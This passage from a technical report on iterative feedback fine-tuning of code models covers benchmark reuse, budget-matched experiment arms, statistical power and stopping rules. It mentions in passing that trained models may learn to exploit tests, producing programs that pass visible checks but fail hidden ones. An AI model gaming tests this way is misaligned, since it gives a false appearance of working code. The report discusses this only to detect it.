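The three comparisons complicate this slightly. Allouah and Duchi (2026, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*) prove that the Ladder's protection weakens as the number of criteria grows, because more models can then be the best under some weighting of the criteria. They also attacked language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. When the feedback covered each criterion, 95% of attacks produced a model that ranked first on the reused test but not on held-out data, compared with 49% when the feedback covered only an overall score. But the attacks used thousands of submissions, and for a small, fixed number of criteria, the test size needed still grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions.

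Using the same test set for a handful of rounds is unlikely to make its scores unreliable. The risk is greater if the team tries dozens of learning rates, prompts and checkpoints on it in every round. A separate test set that the team uses only once, at the end, guards against the problem in both cases.

### A fair test of extra rounds

To find out whether repetition is worth paying for, a team could spend the same annotation budget, say 300 pieces of feedback, in three ways:

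- In the one-round arm, people criticise 300 failures of the original model.
- In the continued arm, they criticise 100 failures in each of three rounds, and each round's training starts from the previous model.
- The restarted arm is the same, except that each round's training starts from the original model.

The continued and restarted runs should either both keep the refinements from earlier rounds or both drop them. Otherwise, an effect of the different data could be mistaken for an effect of continuing rather than restarting.

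Equal budgets may produce different amounts of training data, since later failures may be harder to repair. That difference matters when judging whether repetition is worth the money. To find out whether later refinements are individually better than earlier ones, the team can also train every arm on the same number of refinements.

Each arm also needs the same number of attempts at choosing a learning rate, since unequal rates may have skewed the summary experiment.

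Repeating the experiment with several seeds is the expensive part, because after round one, runs with different seeds make different mistakes and each needs its own feedback. The one-round arm can use the same 300 pieces of feedback for every seed. The continued and restarted arms are identical until the end of round one, so they can share feedback for round two but not for round three. Five seeds would need 300 + 5 × 300 = 1,800 pieces of feedback. At the code experiment's rates, which also covered human repairs, this would cost about $41,000 and take 810 hours.

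The test set also has to be large. In ReST-EM's maths experiment, taking fresh solutions from an improved model added only about 1.6 points. Under the assumptions of the noise table, a paired test with 30 programs per task would need about 920 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size, even if results didn't vary between seeds. MBPP has only 974 tasks, including those for training.

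Mandujano Reyes (2026) argues in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* that a team comparing more than two models should both pair their results and correct for the number of comparisons. Naming one main comparison in advance keeps that correction small. The team should also choose its checkpoints before it runs the final test, as Chang and colleagues did when they repeated their study on new training runs.

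### When to stop, and what it costs

The simplest stopping rule, borrowed from the Ladder, is to continue only while the latest model beats the best previous one on unseen tasks by at least one paired standard error. In the example with 30 programs per task, that is 1.7 points. A round with no true gain would pass this test about 16% of the time, and a round with a true gain of 1.7 points would fail it half the time. Waiting for two failed rounds in a row makes stopping too early less likely, but it requires another round of feedback, which costs up to $2,300 for 100 pieces.

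A clear rise in the share of passing programs that fail the hidden tests is a reason to pause, even if the score on unseen tasks is still rising. Stronger tests may be enough to make the next round worthwhile. They take some computing time and a few hours of someone reading accepted programs.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, propose a stopping rule that needs no held-out tasks. They train a small language model on the questions and answers from one round, then measure how much worse it predicts those from the next. If it predicts both about equally well, the new round contains little that the old one lacked. Fine-tuning stops once the difference has stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds.

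A test of the rule covered six self-training methods over 15 rounds. All six improved, levelled off and then declined. R-Zero, for example, peaked at 43.0% in round four and ended at 28.9%. Stopping by the rule raised average accuracy across the methods from 39.0% to 46.3%, within a point of the result from choosing the best round by its test score. The extra computation was estimated at about 2% for an 8-billion-parameter model.

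The rule is riskier for ILF because it measures whether the text is new without checking whether it is correct, so it would count a new way of exploiting the tests as new information. The small model might also memorise a round of only 78 programs, which would make any later program look new.

A team can stop without proving that the last round gained nothing. Suppose the paired test shows a gain of 1 point, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 4.4. If even a 4.4-point gain wouldn't justify the price of another such round, the team should stop. If it would, the team should first enlarge the test, since running a few hundred more tasks that already have tests costs far less than paying critics. If the team saves the model from every round, it can return to the better model after going on too long, and loses only the money it spent on the extra feedback.
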